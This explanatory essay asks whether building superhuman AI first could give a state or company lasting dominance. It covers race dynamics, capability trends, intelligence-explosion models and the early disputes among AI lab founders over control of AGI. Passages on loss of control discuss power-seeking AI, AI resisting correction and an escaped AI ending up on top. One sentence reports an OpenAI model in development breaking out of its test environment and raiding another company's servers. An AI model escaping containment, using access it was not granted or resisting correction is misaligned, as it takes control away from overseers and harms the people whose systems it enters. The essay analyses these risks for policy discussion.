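# Superhuman AI as a Source of National Dominance and Unbeatable Corporate Advantage

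## What superhuman AI is and why a lead in it might matter

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. People who expect it often hope for cures for diseases, cheap goods and faster science. Since the 1960s, some have also feared that the first state to build it might dominate all the others, and that the first company to build it might gain a lead that no competitor could close. In 2026, that fear influences policy in Washington and Beijing and the plans of the companies that build AI.

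Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a nearer milestone than superhuman AI, is AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable humans. Definitions differ on how capable it must be. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an international relations paper by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), requires AI to match the most competent humans on most tasks. A lower threshold lets people claim sooner that AGI has arrived, and a few already have. Superhuman AI would far exceed either threshold. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice.

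Today's leading AI systems are models, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. Training and running a model both take compute, the processing power of many specialised chips. A frontier company is one that trains the most capable models of its time. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, counts around five in the United States, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI at the head of the field, and China has its own competitors. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Nobody can recall such a model once it is released, and a rival who downloads it gets its capability without paying to train it.

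### What people hope for and what they fear

Optimists argue that if AI can do the work of scientists and engineers, and its owner can run many copies at once, discovery will no longer depend on the supply of trained people. Their hopes include medical breakthroughs, much faster economic growth and enough material goods to remove scarcity as a reason for war. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Sceptics answer that a brilliant idea must still go through procurement and production, which faster thinking does little to shorten.

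The same benefits look dangerous when a rival has them. A country with decades of extra progress would have better weapons, spies and factories than its neighbours, and some writers conclude that it could take over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a superiority that large a decisive strategic advantage.

Companies have a similar fear, because a business that rents AI from a frontier company exposes its data and methods to a supplier that may one day do the same work without it. *AI wars*, a July 2026 opinion column in the Hindustan Times, attributes roughly this view to Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, saying he sees OpenAI and Anthropic as Trojan horses out to steal their customers' businesses. The column is mocking him, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks. It also describes large companies turning to Chinese open-weight models, partly to save money and partly to keep their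 data away from the big American laboratories. Some firms therefore seem to be acting on the fear, though the lower price might explain much of the switch.

National dominance is the graver fear because a dominant state would have no authority above it, while a dominant company would still be subject to a government with courts and police. But corporate dominance can turn into national dominance. According to the same column, Washington may insist on monopolising the results if the companies' bets on superintelligence pay off.

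### Why the same prospect is both a threat and a goal

Suppose two governments each believe that the first to build superhuman AI will dominate. Each would most like to have it alone, but would rather nobody had it than its rival did. If they could reliably monitor each other, both might accept that neither would build it. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count. A government that waits therefore cannot be sure that its rival is waiting too, so it speeds up for its own safety. The rival then sees a greater danger and speeds up as well. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. Gulf News' *Who controls AI rules?* describes the same logic among companies, none of which can slow down because a competitor might get ahead.

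Fear of dominance can therefore lead people to speed up AI development or slow it down. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The physicist Max Tegmark replied that "An AGI race is a suicide race", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). Both thought AGI would be enormously powerful, but they disagreed about whether racing to build it would make anyone safer.

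A government that wants a lead for defence still faces the dilemma. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and he wants democracies to be strong enough to deter aggression. He then asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Neither country would likely be satisfied by the other's promises of good intentions.

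### A rival in control, or nobody

The two fears discussed so far are that a government or a board of directors will use the AI it holds against others. Another fear is that nobody will be in control. Engineers may fail to give a very capable system the goals they intend, which researchers call the alignment problem, and a system much cleverer than its makers might resist correction. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the anarchy of international relations with a hierarchy, but that an AI that escaped control might end up at the top instead. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. In July 2026, Hindustan Times reported a small-scale loss of control, in which an OpenAI model still in development got out of its test environment and raided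 another company's servers.

Someone who fears only a hostile government has a reason to build superhuman AI first, but a friendly winner wouldn't reassure someone who fears loss of control, because the winner would lose control too. Many people have both fears, and the two reinforce each other because a government or company rushing to beat its rival has less time to make its systems safe.

Bauschard uses the second fear to argue against those who want a national lead. He asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics irrelevant. The objection is strong against forecasts of total dominance but much weaker against modest ones. A country with somewhat better AI than its rivals might well have better cyber defences and a richer economy, and such systems need not be beyond anyone's control.

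### Three questions

The claim that whoever builds superhuman AI first will dominate the rest assumes that superhuman AI is coming, that a lead in it would last, and that a lasting lead would give its holder power over others. People often argue about these assumptions as if they were one, and so take evidence for one as evidence for all three.

Superhuman AI would bring dominance only if it is built, a lead in it lasts, and a lasting lead is enough to dominate. For illustration, someone might put the chance of superhuman AI within ten years at 70 percent, the chance that a lead would then last at 40 percent, and the chance that a lasting lead would bring dominance at 50 percent. The chance of all three would then be 14 percent (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5). That makes dominance unlikely, but the risk is still far higher than most governments would ignore, and a government could act as though a rival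 were about to achieve dominance without thinking it likely.

Someone can expect superhuman AI very soon and still doubt that any one developer would keep it to itself. A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. Diffusion, the spread of a capability through publication, copying, theft, hiring or independent discovery, shortens that time. For example, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with some of the shortest timelines in the field, expect AI that replaces human AI researchers in 2027, but also think China could probably steal the recipe for training it and perhaps the weights themselves. An April 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, puts the American lead over China at two to three months, down from an assumed year or more,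 and argues that no single threshold in AI confers a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one.

A lasting lead might still fall short of power. CNAS argues that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks, at a cost that beat the alternatives, and sometimes the conversion could fail. The think tank lists five ways in which AGI might change the balance between the United States and China:

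- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the information that people see
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects further downstream

Not all of these favour the leader. A state that loses control of its AI could lose the power it raced to gain. The Cipher Brief says that the economic gains will go to the country that first puts AI to work across its industries, and that China is probably outpacing the United States in doing so.

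The answers also depend on one another. If AI speeds up AI research so much that each advance hastens the next, which writers call an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could be worth far more than it is today. If superhuman AI arrived slowly, followers would have time to copy and adapt. The pace of progress therefore affects all three questions, and it is the part that people can measure now.

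### Where capability stands in autumn 2026

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50 percent time horizon as how long humans typically take to complete the tasks at which the model has a 50 percent success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model itself may finish them much faster.

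METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer with a three-month lead would have models that handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its follower's. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would let its models handle tasks eight times as long.

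Models did much worse when METR tested them on work that a computer cannot mark right or wrong. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a likely reason in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. The acceleration it measured is mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much in other kinds of work.

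OpenAI's internal figures are lower than a reader might expect from the METR chart. Its agents, models that carry out multi-step jobs independently, completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. Success varied widely with the type of work, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which reported 79 percent for monitoring the training of models and 25 percent for writing the code that runs and serves them. Part of the rise could come from a different mix of tasks, since staff may have changed what they hand to agents as the models improved.

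AI already matches or surpasses the best people in some narrow fields. Specialised AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on standard forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, but apparently not yet on harder ones, such as how one event would change the odds of another. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, its researcher Noam Brown said that the model surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that it solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. The model is still some way from superiority in nearly all intellectual tasks.

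Forecasters draw very different dates from this record. The median forecast in the 2023 survey was an even chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Lifland and colleagues now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the AI researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

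A METR report on Anthropic moved them most. It found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That is a lot of weight to give one uncertain estimate. METR's own range was 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below one half, though "not so far under". Forecasts of short timelines have nonetheless reached military readers. Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026), in the magazine Defense One, reported experts as saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

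Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that short-timeline forecasts wrongly treat benchmark results as a measure of real work, because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and actual research is messy. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend or the AI Futures Project's original scenario would predict, and he finds the gap widening. Much of the dispute is about whether skill at checkable tasks will carry over to judgment, such as choosing which research direction to pursue. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not published equally detailed figures, while the shortest forecasts rely on what METR saw inside Anthropic.

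## 1965–2014: how a short lead might become permanent

The idea that AI could speed up its own development is much older than these measurements. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing thought that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as Muehlhauser recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments. The British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in 1959 and named it an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good expected this process to leave human intelligence far behind.

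I. J. Good was hopeful about ultraintelligent machines. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. He thought someone would probably do so before the end of the twentieth century, which was wrong. He also thought the machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of today's AI. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes that passage, including the condition, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an essay that helped to make the idea popular.

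Good's argument, which Gizmodo calls "a simple and elegant proof", doesn't specify how much better each machine would be than the last. As Yampolskiy explains in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the philosopher David Chalmers later filled this gap by assuming that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. Many small steps would then add up to superintelligence, but they may not if each step is much harder than the one before.

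Good was also comparing machines with people, not rival builders with each other. For a lead to become permanent, the first machine would have to stay ahead of other builders' machines too, and those might be finished only a few months later.

### One project or many

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump, or "foom", in which a single project would pull far ahead within weeks or hours. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. In Hanson's view, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes it, many people invent things over decades or centuries, and each invention gives others a new starting point.

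Hanson described an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that are very good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history have had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

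The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this large head start, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. A secretive project would have to come up with many of those insights alone.

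Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's work lacked recursivity, by which he meant how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A mouse makes an engineer a little faster, but it doesn't make the engineer smarter or produce a second engineer. An AI that improves AI might do both. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the idea and did not see why AIs would build on past success better than human teams do.

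Yudkowsky did accept Hanson's whole list of features that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead grows if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if competitors need inputs from one another, share standards or find out what the others are doing. Hanson noted that the first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every other, whereas the pioneers of farming and industry gained much less over their competitors. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaks.

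Leading AI developers now seem to be only months apart, which fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. But this is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because his mechanism requires AI that can do much of the work of AI research, and companies have only recently come close to having it.

### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) turned the dispute into a comparison between the lag separating the leading project from the next and the takeoff, the time AI would take to get from human level to far above it. If the takeoff is shorter than the lag, the leader will finish its takeoff before anyone else starts one.

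To get an idea of typical lags, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build.

| Technology | Approximate gap between the two countries |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently targeted warheads | 60 months |

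He concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years between projects are typical. A takeoff that lasted hours, days or weeks would fit inside such a gap, so two projects would be very unlikely to go through it at the same time. If it lasted decades, several projects probably would. For a takeoff of intermediate length, either outcome is possible.

Six Cold War projects are a weak basis for a forecast about AI, and all six needed a great deal of new hardware. Bostrom suggested that mathematical inventions might be a closer match. Public-key cryptography, for example, lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. British government cryptographers knew two of its most important ideas from the early 1970s. Secrecy gave Britain a lead of a few years, but academics independently discovered the same ideas in 1976 and 1978.

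Bostrom expected copying to limit the leader's advantage, though not always. A follower in AI might fall too far behind to use the leader's discoveries, much as a racing cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the rider in front. The leader might also stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. If an AI ran the project itself, rivals would have no disgruntled employees to hire or bribe. No frontier company has that last advantage yet, because all of them still depend on human staff.

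A lead could matter even if two projects were in takeoff at the same time. Suppose AI needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover, when its own work starts to drive most of its improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A leader with a six-month head start would finish three months before its follower reached the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, enough for complete world domination.

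The leader could then disable its competitors and form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) had described such an agency as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a machine that nobody could overrule. Once formed, a singleton might last for ever if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenger.

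Even a well-meaning leader might see reasons to form a singleton. A singleton could end arms races, and it could stop anyone else from gaining a decisive advantage and using it to harm the rest of humanity. A leader that left its rivals alone would have to trust them. But Bostrom also noted that when an ordinary state goes bad, other states can overtake it, accept its emigrants or show its people a better way to live, and that under a bad singleton there would be no other states to do this.

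The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for 49 months and did not use it to take over the world. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader thought the country could have done so by attacking Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. A third recalled Bostrom's point that a government would probably not gamble on even odds of hegemony or destruction, but an AI without that caution might. American restraint is therefore somewhat reassuring about how governments would act, but it offers very little reassurance about an AI that has escaped control.

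Bostrom's scenario is still very influential. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), much of the talk of a national AI race, and much of the original case for investing in AI companies, assumes either that the first to reach AGI can lock in its advantage permanently or that the first AGI will kill everyone.

### What a four-month lead is worth

If a follower's capability grows along the same path as a leader's but L months behind, and capability doubles every d months, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower. With a lag of four months, that factor is 2 if capability doubles every four months, 16 if it doubles every month, and 256 if it doubles every half-month.

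The ratio between two projects' capabilities stays the same when both double at the same constant rate. If one project is four months ahead and both double in capability every four months, the leader will still be twice as capable after ten years. The ratio grows only while the doubling time is getting shorter, which is why the fear of a permanent lead depends so heavily on an intelligence explosion.

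A simple model in Bostrom's book shows how suddenly the gap might open. Until the crossover, outside effort doubles the AI's capability every 18 months. After that, the AI's own growing contribution speeds up progress, so the next doubling takes 7.5 months and the AI is a thousand times as capable within about 18 months. A leader four months ahead of a follower on the same path is only about 1.2 times as capable when it reaches the crossover. By the time the leader's capability has grown a thousandfold, the follower has reached only about six times the crossover level, so the leader is almost 170 times as capable.

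These figures assume that diffusion does not shorten the lag. If capability doubles every month and the lag falls from four months to one, the leader goes from 16 times as capable as the follower to twice as capable. The leader's advantage depends only on the ratio of the lag to the doubling time, so if progress becomes eight times as fast while leaks cut the lag to an eighth of its length, the advantage stays the same.

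To be 256 times ahead, the leader also has to keep doubling every half-month for a full four months. If it doubled every month for three months and then every half-month for one, it would be only 32 times ahead. And if AI eventually reaches a ceiling, the follower will reach it four months after the leader and the gap will close. In that case, the leader could make its superiority permanent only by using it to stop the follower before the gap closes.

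It is also unclear what a factor of 16 would mean outside the laboratory. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) discusses the problem of choosing a scale, with chess as one example. On the scale that underlies chess ratings, a player 16 times as strong as another has odds of 16 to 1, and so wins about 94 percent of the games that are not drawn. On the Elo scale, which is a logarithm of the first, the same gap is about 480 points. Neither number would help predict what the player could do outside chess.

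A small project would have to become enormously more productive to outweigh the rest of the world. In the reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave a project with a billion-dollar budget producing only a modest share of world output. To achieve a 10,000-fold gain during a four-month lead, the project would have to double its capability about every nine days. Another reader objected that the project would not have to outproduce the world if it could defeat the world's armies or steal from others. Christiano thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to rob the world without serious consequences. But he agreed that a very fast jump, especially a surprising one, could bring a decisive advantage.

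### Whether progress can feed itself

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such a jump is coming. Rendall and colleagues say his paper "Against the singularity hypothesis" may be among the strongest sceptical arguments. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) places him among critics who find too little support for the premise that growth will accelerate rapidly or for assumptions about what more intelligence would achieve in practice.

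One reason for doubt is diminishing returns. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that an AI could keep improving itself forever and still gain only a limited amount of intelligence. If each improvement is half as large as the last, the AI's intelligence will never more than double. Walsh also objects that being intelligent enough to do a task is different from being able to improve one's own intelligence.

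Research in general seems to be getting harder. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Steady progress would then require research effort to double every 13 years, which is a serious problem for the idea that discovery will speed up by itself. An explosion is still possible, because a company that could copy AI researchers might double that effort in months if it had enough computers to run them.

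*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research, describes serious limits, including a shortage of computers. AI also gets worse when it trains itself without any outside signal, and current systems lack research taste, the ability to choose problems worth working on. But according to the survey, none of this limits what AI could achieve if it improved itself within bounds while people directed the work. A company could still pull ahead that way, though probably not in weeks.

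AI researchers are divided over the argument for an intelligence explosion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which their views had hardly changed since 2016. Across three related questions, the median respondent did not expect an explosion but thought it a substantial possibility.

### How long each generation takes

Ord has worked out what the most extreme kinds of explosion would require. He starts from an equation that economists often use, dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the AI's capability, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly capability speeds up its own growth. If r is 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, the doubling time keeps shrinking and capability reaches infinity at a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord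 doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to get that far, but the equation might fit the earlier growth.

The equation also helps to clarify the disagreement about diminishing returns. In a standard model of economic growth, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and A is how efficiently it uses them, then r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive if λ is larger than β, because the extra AI labour then more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Walsh in effect assumes that λ is no larger than β.

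Ord mainly criticizes this approach for treating the feedback as continuous. In reality, someone has to design and train each new system before it can help to build the next. He calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. If it is fixed, capability can still grow faster than any exponential, but it cannot reach infinity by a given date because only a finite number of generations fit before then.

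A singularity therefore requires the time each generation takes to shrink towards zero, quickly enough that the total stays finite. Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then use the faster computers to double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. The endless series of doublings takes four years in total. But if the generations last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length has no limit and there is no singularity, however much each generation improves on the last.

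Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, but repeating this would probably soon stop helping if the model itself stayed the same. Better ways of training models take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as AI took over more of the research, then settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off. If a rival stayed a fixed time behind, the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's would rise during the acceleration, hold steady during the fast exponential and shrink as growth levelled off. But Ord leaves open whether every explosion would end at the same level, and a leader whose explosion ended higher could stay ahead.

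It would be hard to tell which kind of growth was under way. Monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 percent could continue in the same pattern forever without reaching a singularity, though it might look like the approach to one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model and also finds that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop. Ord adds that METR's time horizon could in theory become infinite if a model was perfectly reliable on a fairly narrow range of tasks. He suggests that governments might require frontier companies to report their generation times.

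A lead could become much more valuable without anything so dramatic. In Ord's example, AI makes research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, so each year brings a decade of progress. A four-month lead would then equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. That falls between the American leads over the Soviet Union in fusion bombs (36 months) and fission bombs (49 months), and neither lead gave the United States control of the world.

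## 2010–2019: founders of AI laboratories fear a rival's control

The founders of the leading AI laboratories also thought that building AGI first might bring enormous power, and they worried about who would hold it. DeepMind's founders tried to prevent their parent company, Google, from controlling AGI. OpenAI's founders also hoped to deny Google that control, and they set up a rival to DeepMind. Within two years, some of them feared that one of their fellow founders could gain it instead.

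### DeepMind and its owner

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis spoke about ways of building AGI at a conference near San Francisco, as Hodson recounts in *DeepMind and Google*. DeepMind, the company he founded, could have stayed independent, but Google offered it compute and steady funding, and bought it in 2014.

DeepMind's leaders wanted protection in return. According to 9to5Google, which quotes Hodson's article, Google and DeepMind signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It reportedly stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and gave an Ethics Board, rather than Google, sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might build. This account rests on one unnamed person familiar with the deal. Outsiders did not know who sat on the board, but all three of DeepMind's founders were rumoured to be on it, which would have made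 it less independent than its name suggests.

The founders kept asking for more autonomy. Their proposals included a legal structure like those used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. In 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks had failed and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which quotes the Wall Street Journal. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. DeepMind's bargaining power was greatest before the sale, since afterwards it depended on Google for money and computers.

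### "Someone other than Google"

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails released through Musk's later lawsuit and on OpenAI's website.

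A month later Altman suggested a laboratory that would build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he called the distributed version of the future. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it was unclear: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to all of it.

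OpenAI announced itself as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk had written in a draft opening statement that the power of digital intelligence should not be overly concentrated, and Altman kept the idea in his version. The Verge, summarising the trial exhibits, credits Musk with drafting most of the mission. In February 2016 Musk told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk was describing a rival, and DeepMind's own founders were trying at the time to limit what Google could do with their work.

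The name OpenAI suggested that the laboratory would publish everything, and critics soon objected. In January 2016 Musk forwarded an email from someone who argued that giving AI away might make the world more dangerous. The co-founder Ilya Sutskever, a former Google researcher, agreed that if AI improved suddenly and unsafe AI was easier to build than safe AI, publication would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. He wrote that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to its goal, and that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied only "Yup", so within a month of the launch the founders had privately accepted that they might one day keep the workings of powerful AI secret.

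### The founders fear one of their own

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that compute mattered more than they had thought. In July Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, then separate from DeepMind, had around 100,000, more than 160 times OpenAI's total. He thought someone could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. Although OpenAI had been founded to prevent control of AI from becoming concentrated, he proposed that it "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage" through exclusive access to a new chip design.

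OpenAI's founders also discussed China. When Musk read that Beijing wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, he wrote that China would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. Brockman answered that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually a government project.

Nonprofits struggle to raise billions, so the founders negotiated over a for-profit company. Musk wanted control at the start, and on 13 September he proposed that he would appoint four directors and that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three more seats. The board would later grow to 12 or perhaps 16 members. At 16 he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level, and he wrote that his initial control would "change quickly". But a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so Musk's four appointees could block any newcomer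 who would have diluted his majority.

A week later Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, with the subject "Honest Thoughts". He wrote that the structure gave Musk "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but Sutskever and Brockman had seen in the negotiation how much control mattered to him. They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, so they thought it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator if he chose, particularly when other structures were available. They also disagreed with Musk's argument that their freedom to leave was their greatest power, because they expected a company on the way to AGI to matter far more than anyone who left it.

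They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, which they could not understand, and whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They worried about giving any one person a position that he could keep after circumstances and intentions had changed. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and they should either leave or continue as a nonprofit. Altman said that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

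In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He forwarded a proposal by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thought Tesla could pay for OpenAI's work and warned that publishing research while falling behind might help Google for free. Musk left the board in February. In December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant without a dramatic change at 0 percent, and said it had to raise billions a year or give up. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that would cap investors' returns.

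### The Charter

In 2018, between Musk's departure and the creation of the new company, OpenAI published its Charter. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its first principle commits OpenAI to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It does not define how much power would be undue. OpenAI states in the Charter that its main duty is to humanity. It expects to need substantial resources, but promises to minimise conflicts of interest.

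In the section on safety, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with too little time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

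The Charter does not name anyone to decide whether the other project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and had at least that chance of success. In practice the decision would fall to OpenAI's leaders, who would have to give up their own project if they answered yes. Forecasts would rarely settle the matter. The AI Futures Project's range for the automation of white-collar work, for example, runs from below an even chance to above it. And if two laboratories were only two months apart, each could claim that the other had not come close first, so the promise would be easiest to avoid in the kind of race it was written for.

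The Charter also says that OpenAI must be on the cutting edge of AI, because policy work and advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI therefore promised both to keep up with the leaders and to stop competing with one of them to assist it. The promise to assist is also in tension with the promise not to concentrate power. If OpenAI gave its staff and computers to the leader, the leader would have more time for safety but one fewer competitor to restrain it.

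OpenAI treated the promise as a real safeguard for some years. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the promise, alongside the cap on investors' returns, as a way of giving the company better incentives. But the Charter provides for no outside judge or penalty, so a competitor would have trouble forcing OpenAI to give the promised help.

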